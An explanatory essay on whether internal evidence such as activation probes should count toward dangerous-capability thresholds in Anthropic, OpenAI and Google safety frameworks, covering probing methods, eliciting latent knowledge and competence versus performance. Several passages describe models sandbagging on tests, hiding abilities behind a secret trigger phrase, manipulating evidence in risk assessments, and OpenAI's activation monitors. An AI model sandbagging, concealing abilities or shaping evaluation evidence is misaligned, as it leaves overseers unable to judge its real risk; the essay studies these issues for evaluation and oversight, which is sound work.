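# Should latent knowledge found by internal inspection count toward dangerous capability thresholds?

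## Capability thresholds and the evidence company frameworks accept

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI company or a regulator requires added safeguards, reporting or delay. The usual example is a model that could help a person with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. Its developer should guard it more closely than a model that could not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a framework that sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research, among other dangers. The companies mostly test whether a model has reached a threshold by giving it tasks and grading the results.

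Researchers can also look inside a model, and what they find can differ from its test results. Suppose, for illustration, that a company gives a new model 200 multiple-choice questions about growing and handling a dangerous virus. The model declines to answer half of them and does no better than guesswork on the rest. A researcher then records the numbers that the network computes as it processes each question, and trains a small classifier to pick the correct option from those recordings. On questions not used in training, the classifier is right 80 percent of the time. Judged by its answers, the model is useless to someone trying to make a weapon, but the recordings suggest that the network contains something that separates right answers from wrong ones. The companies' frameworks do not settle whether this second finding should bring the threshold's obligations into force, though several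 passages come close.

### Terms

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. The model processes each question in layers, and each layer uses the weights to compute new numbers, called activations, which depend on the input. A probe, like the one in the example, is a classifier that predicts a fact from activations.

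Internal evidence comes from a model's activations or weights. Behavioural evidence comes from what the model outputs or does, including after testers have reworded the question, supplied tools or trained the model further. Latent knowledge is information that a model encodes but that does not appear in its ordinary outputs.

A model may score low on a test because it lacks the knowledge, but a low score can have other causes. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, which is called refusal training, so a model may decline a question it could answer. The testers may also have done a poor job of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. In the version history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting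 the model reason in steps before answering or taking the best of several attempts. The model may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on a test. A model can sandbag without any strategy of its own, for instance because someone has trained it to hide a skill.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. A model may contain extensive knowledge of virology and still give no uplift if the person could have done as well with a search engine.

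### Thresholds as descriptions of ability

The frameworks change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through eight revisions since September 2023, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, the newest listed by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now at version 2, is the oldest of the three texts, dating from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite and named two causes: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing, and another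 model, Astra, appeared to be near the framework's highest cybersecurity level. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level.

On biological and chemical weapons the three companies set the following levels.

| Level | Ability that marks it | What the company does there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | The system can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe | Keeps up its existing "ASL-3" protections: filters on dangerous exchanges, access controls, security against theft |
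| Anthropic, novel weapons | The system can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit | Extends protections of at least that strength to a wider set of uses |
| OpenAI, High | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, and security controls |
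| OpenAI, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, tracked level | The model gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm | Assesses the remaining risk before outside release |
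| Google, critical level | The model gives the same actors uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Adds a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable |

Every row describes something a person could do with the model or the model could do alone, and none contains a test score. Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests. Its first policy named evaluations in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the threshold, reasoning that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. In the current version, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it wants developers to make a strong argument about risk instead.

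Whether internal evidence can count toward a threshold depends partly on the verb that defines the threshold. Google defines its critical levels in general as the minimal set of capabilities that a model "must possess" to cause severe harm. This wording favours counting internal evidence, because a model can possess a capability it has never shown. But the verbs vary in the individual levels. A model reaches the manipulation level when it "possesses" certain capabilities, the biological level when it "provides" uplift, and one of the levels for AI research when it "has been used" to speed up AI development. Reading activations could not establish the last of these, since it concerns events in the world. The same is true of one branch of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling in the rate of AI progress that the company observes or expects.

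Latent knowledge is only partial evidence that a model has crossed a biological threshold. A model needs knowledge to help a novice, and a probe may find that knowledge. But all three companies measure the help against what the novice could have done without the model, and the activations contain no information about that.

### Measurement by behaviour

OpenAI explains how it measures capability in the most detail. Its evaluations should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Testers therefore run the model at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. They use a version that almost never refuses, which they may have to build separately. If the company intends to release the weights, testers should also consider training the model further, because an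 adversary could do the same.

OpenAI counts refusal as a safeguard and measures ability without it, so the refusals in the example would not lower the model's measured ability. The same passage also ties ability to access. If only someone who held the weights could extract a piece of latent knowledge, then under OpenAI's wording that knowledge would count for a model whose weights the company planned to publish, but might not count for a model that the public could reach only through a chat window. The possibility of theft makes this distinction less clear because, as Google recognises, whoever obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use the capabilities they block.

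Google and OpenAI both accept that their own testers will miss things. Google notes that other actors may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use, but gives no figure for how far above that bound the true ability could be. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold, but the company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about the size of the margin. The companies therefore acknowledge a gap between measured and actual ability but have no agreed way to estimate it. A probe is one possible way, but it estimates what a model encodes, which may be more than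 anyone could get the model to use.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, receives the results in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert testing or a laboratory study. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

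Latent knowledge would do the most damage at that last step. A rule-out is a judgment that a model is below a threshold, made with enough confidence to omit the safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for compliance with Californian and European rules, explains that some of the company's evaluations can help rule a threshold out, but that a good result on them does not prove the model has reached it. Such tests therefore support a conclusion only when the model scores poorly, and a successful probe would call that poor score into doubt. Companies already have difficulty ruling thresholds out. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that confident rule-outs were becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI has at times treated a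 model as over a threshold because it could not rule the threshold out.

### The sandbagging clause

Only OpenAI has a specific rule for sandbagging, which is when a model holds back on its tests. It places sandbagging among its Research Categories, areas it studies but has not yet set formal thresholds for, and lists a potential response. Testers who believe a model is sandbagging should find an elicitation method that overcomes it. If they can't, they should use "a conservative upper bound of the model's non-sandbagged evaluation results", meaning a score near the top of what the model might have achieved.

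Internal evidence fits this clause more naturally than any other part of the three frameworks. A probe could help to show that a model was holding back, and the probe's accuracy could inform the upper bound. OpenAI provides for neither use in the clause. It does not specify what would establish sandbagging, how testers should calculate the bound, or how cautious a "conservative" bound has to be. Because the bound applies to evaluation results, someone would also have to convert the probe's accuracy into a score that the model could plausibly have earned by answering. In the example, the probe's 80 percent accuracy does not mean that the model would have scored 80 percent had it tried.

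OpenAI's definition of sandbagging is also limited to an ability and propensity to respond to tests in a way that "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions". This covers a model that hides knowledge from testers but shares it with users. Read literally, it does not cover a model that also withholds the knowledge in ordinary use, even if a probe finds it. OpenAI may have intended this, since knowledge that never comes out harms no one. But thousands of people will try to manipulate the model after its release, so the knowledge may still come out.

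### Openings for other evidence

Each company also uses general language that could cover a study of a model's activations. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model covered, it must set out its evaluations and, as appropriate, "other evidence we considered" in assessing the risk. OpenAI bases its decision on a holistic judgment of the "totality of available evidence", and a deep dive may include any activity that the Safety Advisory Group requests. The companies probably had other kinds of evidence in mind when they wrote this language. OpenAI's one example of further evidence is information about how sound an evaluation's method is, which concerns the test more than the model.

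Google's framework could admit evidence from internal inspection earlier in the process, through its alert thresholds. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. It says that alert thresholds may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments and "other sources of information". When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, but does not automatically apply the full safeguards. Because this response is modest, the alert threshold is a plausible place to use evidence of uncertain strength. The tracked levels in the table are separate capability thresholds for a smaller degree of harm, and a model that reaches one receives proportionate mitigations. Google assesses them with the same kind of test as the critical levels.

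Google also comes nearest to ranking its evidence. In its glossary, it calls early warning evaluations, which test for specific threats, "the most direct evidence" of whether a model has reached a threshold. Any other evidence, presumably including a probe, is less direct. This ranking is reasonable, because completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability more conclusively than any reading of its activations could. The ranking is less helpful when the model fails the task, as in the example. When Google decides whether an updated model needs a full assessment, it considers the model's size and origin, which are not behavioural evidence, along with its benchmark scores. These facts can prompt more testing, but Google does not treat them as proof of a dangerous ability.

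None of the three companies states how much weight internal evidence should have in a threshold decision. Google does not mention interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs, anywhere in its framework. OpenAI does not mention it in the chapter on measuring capabilities. Anthropic mentions it once, in its plans for systematic alignment assessments, which examine the behavioural patterns and propensities of its Claude models. Anthropic has therefore committed to using internal methods to assess what its models tend to do, but it has not said what role they should have in assessing what the models can do, which is what capability thresholds concern.

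In one passage, Anthropic gives a reason to look beyond behaviour. It warns that, at the threshold for automated research, AI systems may be highly capable of deception and may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments. It recommends to the whole industry that analyses then consider carefully whether the systems have manipulated key evidence, though it does not promise to follow such recommendations alone. It also does not propose internal evidence as the remedy, but an assessor who took the warning seriously would want some evidence that the model could not easily shape through its answers.

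OpenAI already uses activations daily for another purpose, monitoring its most capable models. In the system it described in August 2026, classifiers inspect the activations at every token (a word or word fragment) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

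At OpenAI, a signal from a model's activations can start a chain of events that stops a training run, but the company has not stated how much weight such a signal would carry in a decision about a threshold. A monitor looks for what a model is doing at the moment. Other systems and then people check its alarms, and a mistaken pause wastes some hours of work. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can hold up a release or, at OpenAI's Critical level, halt development. It would therefore be sensible to ask for stronger evidence for such a finding, though OpenAI has not said how much stronger.

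### The example under the three frameworks

A company could give the probe in the example full weight or none and still comply with its own framework. At OpenAI, the testers would first repeat the 200 questions with a version of the model that does not refuse. If that version answered every question but did no better than guessing, its score would fall below the indicative threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group could close the matter. The group would see the probe result only if someone included it in the Capabilities Report, where OpenAI asks for noteworthy observations that affect how to read the scores. The group could then order a deep dive. Under a separate provision of the framework, OpenAI would begin work on safeguards before any formal finding if it thought the model was likely to cross the threshold.

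Google's response would depend largely on whether its alert threshold counted probe results. If it did, the finding could lead to a closer assessment and a response plan. If the assessors then judged that the model was still far from the critical level and its risks were acceptable, they could respond by moving the alert threshold.

Anthropic could discuss the probe in its next Risk Report and argue for whatever weight it thought right. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Outside reviewers could object in public. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how capability evaluations can mislead, but it requires an outside review only in limited circumstances. The finding might change little at the lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds, because the company already plans to keep the corresponding protections in place. It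 would matter more at the higher threshold, where the company has to judge whether a model can replace a specialist who is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world.

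## What separates latent knowledge from capability

The probe's success on the 200 virology questions is a fact about the model's activations, while a biological threshold concerns what a person could achieve with the model's help. At least three intermediate claims separate the two, and a finding can support one without supporting the next.

### Five claims about a model

Information is *decodable* when a probe can recover it from the activations. This is a weak condition because the model may not use the information. For example, a model's activations may encode which virus family a question concerns, even though no later layer uses this. If a researcher erased that information, the model's answers would stay the same.

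A model *uses* information when its later computation depends on that information, so that changing the relevant activations predictably changes the output. It may use information that it can't put into words. Most English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but few could state the rule. Similarly, a model might use an internal estimate of how fast cells multiply to predict the next line of a laboratory notebook, yet give wrong answers to direct questions about growth rates however the tester words them.

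Knowledge is *statable* if some elicitation gets the model to express it. The elicitation can include further training, as long as that training doesn't supply the facts. Many students could state every fact in a virology course and still ruin the first culture they planned. A model like this would pass a written test but fail at the *task*, which might be to produce a complete plan for growing a virus and correct the plan when something goes wrong.

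A model that completes the task may still give no *uplift*, because a specialist could have written the same plan unaided and a novice might lack the equipment or manual skill to carry it out.

These claims do not form a strict order. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that cannot create malware itself. A model that can only state facts might greatly help a team of experts who are stuck on one step because they lack a single fact. A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer.

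### Competence, performance and the obstacles between them

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, which is a system's underlying knowledge, from performance, which is how the system behaves when prompted to express that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s, and the psychologist Firestone (2020) applies it to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Infants, for instance, drop their toys with no apparent thought for gravity. But when psychologists show them puppet shows in which some objects rest on a surface and others float unsupported, the infants stare longer at the floating ones. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along and that poor motor control hid it.

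Removing an obstacle can also confirm that the knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. OpenAI similarly tests a version of a model that almost never refuses, which lets it rule out refusal as the explanation if that version still fails.

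Probing a model resembles measuring an infant's gaze, because both can detect knowledge that the subject's other behavior fails to show. But having that knowledge doesn't imply being able to act on it. An infant who stares at a floating block cannot yet build a tower. Firestone treats motor control as a superficial constraint, which is right for a psychologist who wants to know what infants understand, but motor control is what matters most to a parent deciding whether to leave a vase within reach. Assessments against a capability threshold should set aside the constraints that a user could remove. These usually include refusals but not an inability to plan, unless better software or a more skilled user can make up for it.

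### What it would mean for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin turn the idea of hidden competence into a definition. Philosophers have often analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. It is not obvious that a language model tries to do anything, so Harding and Sharadin use a condition on its outputs instead. On their definition, a model can perform a task if there are some background conditions under which, across relevant questions, outputs best explained as directed at the task reliably succeed. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for sampling words from the model's predictions. Harding and Sharadin call directedness at a task "trying", without implying that the model has a will.

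Their test for whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the question and see how the answer changes. Suppose we ask a model for 23 + 34. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will also give the right answer, but that answer will not change with the numbers, so it is no evidence that the model can add. A model whose answers respond to the right changes in the question but are usually wrong is trying to add but cannot.

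To apply the definition, an evaluator asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and checks whether the rest succeed reliably. Refusals are therefore discarded, not counted as failures. In the virology example, this leaves only the answers that were no better than guesses. If those answers also changed whenever a tester reworded the question, they would not count as attempts either, and the evaluator would have nothing to judge. Consistent but wrong answers would be evidence against the ability, at least under those conditions.

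Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any claim of ability when a model makes attempts on only a narrow range of questions. They suggest that evaluators might then judge success by the model's internal states, such as whether it represents a particular property of the question. This gives internal evidence an explicit, though small, role in an account of capability. None of the three company frameworks gives it an explicit role. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions could show that a model internally separates right options from wrong ones, but it would not establish whether the model would write a working plan if it tried.

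Purely behavioural definitions of capability exclude latent knowledge until it changes behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum probability of solving a task within a set amount of computation, which separates a stable capability from a lucky guess. These definitions suit people who want to improve a model and can test each new version. A regulator who relied on them alone would miss any skill that nobody had yet elicited. The minimum probability is still useful for thresholds, because a correct plan that appears once in a thousand attempts helps only a user who can recognise it among the incorrect ones.

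### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing truths about it. Someone can recite the principles of good chess and still play badly. Ryle also argued that if acting intelligently always required consulting a truth first, consulting it would itself be an act that a person could do well or badly, and so would require consulting another truth, without end. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. In their view, someone who knows how to swim knows that a certain way of swimming is a way for them to swim, and grasps it practically.

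The virology probe doesn't demonstrate know-how on either view, because picking out true options is no sign that the model has any practical grasp of the subject. The gap between knowledge and know-how is probably narrower for a language model than for a person, since the model only has to write the instructions. It would need to put steps in a workable order, anticipate what could go wrong and diagnose failures from the user's description. The user, or someone the user could recruit, would have to supply the manual skill.

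### When an internal state counts as a belief

People say that a model "knows" a fact when a probe can recover it, but knowledge ordinarily involves belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four conditions that an internal state should meet, each to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

- Accuracy: what a researcher reads from the state is mostly right, on questions where the model should be right.
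- Coherence: a statement and its negation give opposite readings, and a rewording gives the same one.
- Uniformity: one method of reading works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state in producing its output.

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects truth, because the true statements in most test sets also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that another team had trained to separate true statements from false ones, using only statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

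The virology probe has passed only a test of accuracy. A researcher could easily check coherence by rewording the questions, and uniformity by trying the probe on bacteria. To check use, the researcher would have to alter the activations so that they mark a true statement as false, then see whether the model's answers get worse. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is hard to test in general, because nobody has a good account of how a language model combines its beliefs with everything else that shapes its output.

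A model could probably meet a capability threshold without believing the information it holds. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs instructions that work, and a model could supply them while writing dialogue for a fictional character. Coherence and uniformity matter here mainly as signs that the probe has found information about virology rather than a quirk of the test. Use matters more, because information that the model does not use in its computation is less likely to reach a user.

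### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to report what it knows. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. In some sequences a thief tampers with the camera, and the video shows a diamond that is no longer there. An AI that predicts this video correctly must in some sense have registered the tampering. But it outputs only video, so it uses the knowledge without stating it.

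One remedy is to train an added component to answer questions, using cases simple enough for people to check. But two different components would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" puts the model's internal representation of events into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers accordingly. Their answers differ only where people most need the truth, when the tampering is too clever for them to notice.

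Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, defining an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world, given what it observes. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training cases, and that training does not favour any of the models that perform equally well on those cases. If the evaluator's mistakes occur during training and follow a pattern that a model can learn, every fully capable model ends up simulating the evaluator. The impossibility result does not show how often such training would work in practice, and it does not cover feedback based on a model's internals, which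 Friedl and colleagues recommend trying.

In this literature, "latent" means hidden from the person who asks the question. A fact about virology may be in every textbook and still be latent because the model's ordinary outputs do not show it. Whether experts already know the fact matters for thresholds. When the threat is a known weapon, testers can check the model's answers, and a model that merely simulated an expert would still reveal the dangerous facts, since the expert is right. Novel threats, which feature in the higher biological levels at Anthropic and OpenAI, may have no known answers to check against. In that case, a model could repeat what experts believe while basing its own predictions on more accurate knowledge. A probe trained on the experts' labels might reproduce their errors too.

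Even a complete solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge would produce only statements. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to define knowledge formally, but one of their informal signs of it is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and that this tracking improves the model's predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use is nearly the same. Both groups therefore require more than decodable information, but neither asks whether the model could complete a dangerous task.

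### Hard cases

If a threshold is worded as "the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon", whether a model meets it often depends on who the novice is and what access they have.

The most common case is a model trained to refuse. Harding and Sharadin argue that refusal training mostly reduces how often a model attempts a harmful task and doesn't change its chance of success when it does attempt one. They point out that this training makes few changes to the weights compared with earlier training, that a little more training easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it. So if the model's answers would help a novice, the model meets the threshold, despite its refusals, for anyone who can find such a prompt or retrain a copy of the weights. It does not help a novice who asks plainly and accepts the refusal.

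Perfect refusal is harder to judge. If no prompt could make a model attempt a task, most people would say it had lost the ability, though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and mention a fix from the literature on human abilities, which requires that some action that would bring success be practically available to the agent. For a language model, they measure availability by how likely the model is to produce the action. By this standard, a model that always refuses lacks the ability, and it doesn't help anyone who can only send it prompts. But someone who stole the weights might still train the refusals away. Harding and Sharadin would call the result a new model, though they accept that success after very little training is indirect evidence about the old one. For a capability threshold, it hardly matters whether the retrained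 model counts as new.

Suppose someone has trained a model to answer dangerous questions only after a secret phrase. The phrase is part of the prompt, so it counts as a background condition. The definition requires only that the model succeed under some background conditions, so the model has the ability in full. Harding and Sharadin can exclude a prompt that contains an entire protocol, because a model that printed the protocol would be repeating text and not attempting the task. But a short phrase with no virology in it cannot have supplied the knowledge. The model meets the threshold for anyone who has the phrase or stumbles on it, and perhaps for anyone who can retrain the weights, but it is useless to everyone else. Testers without the phrase could easily conclude by mistake that the model falls below the threshold. Internal evidence would be most valuable here, because the model has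 the full ability but doesn't show it without the phrase.

A probe might give the same reading on a model that holds all the relevant facts but cannot combine them into a plan. Such a model fails at the task even when it tries, so the threshold is probably not met for a novice who needs a plan. An expert could combine the facts, but would often have known them already or known where to look. Whether the model meets the threshold could also depend on the software around it. If a program that splits the work into stages enabled the model to plan, Harding and Sharadin would normally treat the program as another background condition and credit the model with the ability. They make an exception for very complex software, which they think creates a new model. OpenAI tests with the best available scaffolds, which helps it avoid missing an ability of this kind.

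A model may also recognise that a topic is hazardous without knowing the method. A model that refuses dangerous questions must have some way to tell them from harmless ones, and a probe could read that distinction from its activations with high accuracy. The distinction would also pass the test of use, since altering it would change which questions the model refused. Yet it would not meet the threshold for any user, except in the trivial sense that a refusal might hint to a malicious person that a line of enquiry was promising. Anyone who reports latent hazardous knowledge therefore has to show that the probe separates correct methods from incorrect ones, not just dangerous subjects from safe ones.

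A library contains virology textbooks but takes no action. Read as a bare conditional, Harding and Sharadin's definition would count a library as capable, because something that never makes an attempt never fails in one. Their revised definition avoids this result, since a library has no actions available to it. But libraries do help people, and a patient novice who can read scientific papers may learn a good deal in one. A library stays below a threshold because the companies define uplift by comparison with a baseline, and OpenAI's baseline, the tools available in 2021, already included libraries.

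A model could therefore meet a threshold without trying in any rich sense. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that would estimate the probability of statements and have no goals of its own. They argue that it would be safe from dangers arising within the system, but their argument does not cover deliberate misuse by people. Such a predictor would be as passive as a library but far easier to consult, because it would answer a user's particular question.

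A model is hard to consult when only a probe can reach its knowledge, but someone could still use the model and probe together as a crude tool for choosing between options. Building the tool would require access to the model's activations and a set of similar questions with known answers. The user would also have to supply the candidate answers. A novice could do little with it, but a specialist choosing between several plausible methods might learn something.

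## How knowledge is read from a model's internals

A probe is one of several tools for reading a model's activations. These tools differ in whether they can show that information is decodable, that the model uses it, or that the model can state it. A harmless example is the fact that, by tradition, John wrote the fourth Gospel. A model that answers "John" when asked who wrote it has stated the fact. Internal methods become interesting when the model answers "Mark" or declines to answer, and a researcher looks for "John" inside the network.

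### Linear probes

A linear probe takes in one activation vector, the list of activations (often several thousand) at one layer for one word. Call this list h. The probe has its own list w, with one number for each number in h, and a single extra number b. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w·h means multiplying each activation in h by the matching entry in w and adding up the products. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that a statement is true. If h were just (2, −1) and w were (1.5, 0.5), the products would add up to 2.5. Adding b = −0.5 would give 2, and p would be about 0.88.

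To set w and b, the researcher needs labelled examples. For the Gospel fact, these might be several hundred statements about authors, half of them true ("Herman Melville wrote *Moby-Dick*") and half false. The researcher runs each statement through the model and, without changing the model's weights, adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Suppose the probe then gives 0.9 for "John wrote the fourth Gospel" and 0.1 for the same sentence with "Mark". Because the training set contains no statements about the Gospels, the difference has to come from the activations. Guessing would get this one pair right half the time, though, so the researcher needs to test the probe on many such held-out statements before calling the truth about authorship decodable.

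Researchers need to choose a probe's layer on data outside the test set, because if they try 40 layers on the test set and report the best score, that score is partly luck. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) probed for whether an AI agent had used a tool unsafely. They chose the layer on validation data, which are examples set aside for comparing versions of a probe, and then scored the chosen version once on a separate test set. They also built pairs of records with identical messages and actions, in which only the description of the tool differed. Three guard models, which label an agent's conduct safe or unsafe, did no better than chance at picking out the unsafe record, but a direction in their activations ranked up to 94 percent of the pairs correctly. When Jiao and Anderson instead edited the description of a tool that the agent never called, the internal signal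 fell to near chance, so the direction was not just detecting an edit.

That is a clear case of information that is decodable but missing from the output. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and declined towards the last one, from which a guard produces its label. The same work also shows that a probe's performance can depend heavily on its training data. Averaged over six benchmarks, one linear probe scored 80.7 out of 100 when its training data included examples from each benchmark, and 62.6 when the data excluded the tested benchmark. The best existing guard scored about 61 or 62 in both comparisons.

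A probe can therefore show at most that a certain layer contains information matching the labels, for inputs like those in the test. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find a lot of this information, including sentence length and grammatical categories. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care about what to conclude from its presence. The probe may also learn part of the task itself, which researchers check for with control tasks.

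### Searching for truth without labels

A labelled probe cannot be trained on questions that nobody can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without the answers by relying on logic: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" or, here, "Did John write the fourth Gospel?" The researcher completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No" and records the activations for both. The two sets of vectors differ partly because the last word differs, so the researcher subtracts each set's average from its members. A linear probe then turns the "Yes" vector into a probability p⁺ and the "No" vector into a probability p⁻. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all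 the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5. The right-hand term penalises this because it is small only if one of the probabilities is near zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. With both probabilities at 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25. The final estimated probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

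Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, to see whether the models would imitate the errors. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the model's activations still separated true from false even though its answers had become less reliable.

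Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the logic applies not only to truth but to any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Both terms are then zero, so the probe is perfect by the method's own standard. The proof does not establish that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could read the property from the activations.

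Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, which the method had sorted well into positive and negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50 percent, and many of the probes instead perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. When the prompt described only Alice's general outlook, in the same words every time, almost half of the probes still followed that outlook on the topic it affected. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed an extra normalising step to keep probes from finding prominent features instead of knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect confusion between a model's knowledge and that of a character it simulates to persist in later unsupervised methods.

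The search shows that the activations fall into two prominent groups, but the researcher still needs some known answers to find out what the groups mean. Burns and colleagues' method does not determine which group is "true", so they scored it using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires known answers. This limits the method for novel weapons, where assessors would most want to use it because they may have no known answers.

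### Sparse features and single neurons

Sparse autoencoders also work without labels, but they look for many concepts at once. An autoencoder of this kind is a second network that takes in an activation vector h and computes a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds h from the few entries that remain. In a simple version,

f = ReLU(Eh + c) and ĥ = Df + d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the numbers in E, D, c and d. The training penalises the difference between h and the rebuilt ĥ, and also the total size of the entries in f, which forces the network to be economical. Researchers call each entry a feature, and name it by reading the passages on which it is largest. For the question about the fourth Gospel, the active features might be ones for the New Testament, for authorship and for the name John.

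If the three features are named correctly, the output is evidence of which concepts are active. It doesn't show that the model encodes the fact that John wrote the Gospel, because the same features could be active just before the model outputs a denial of it.

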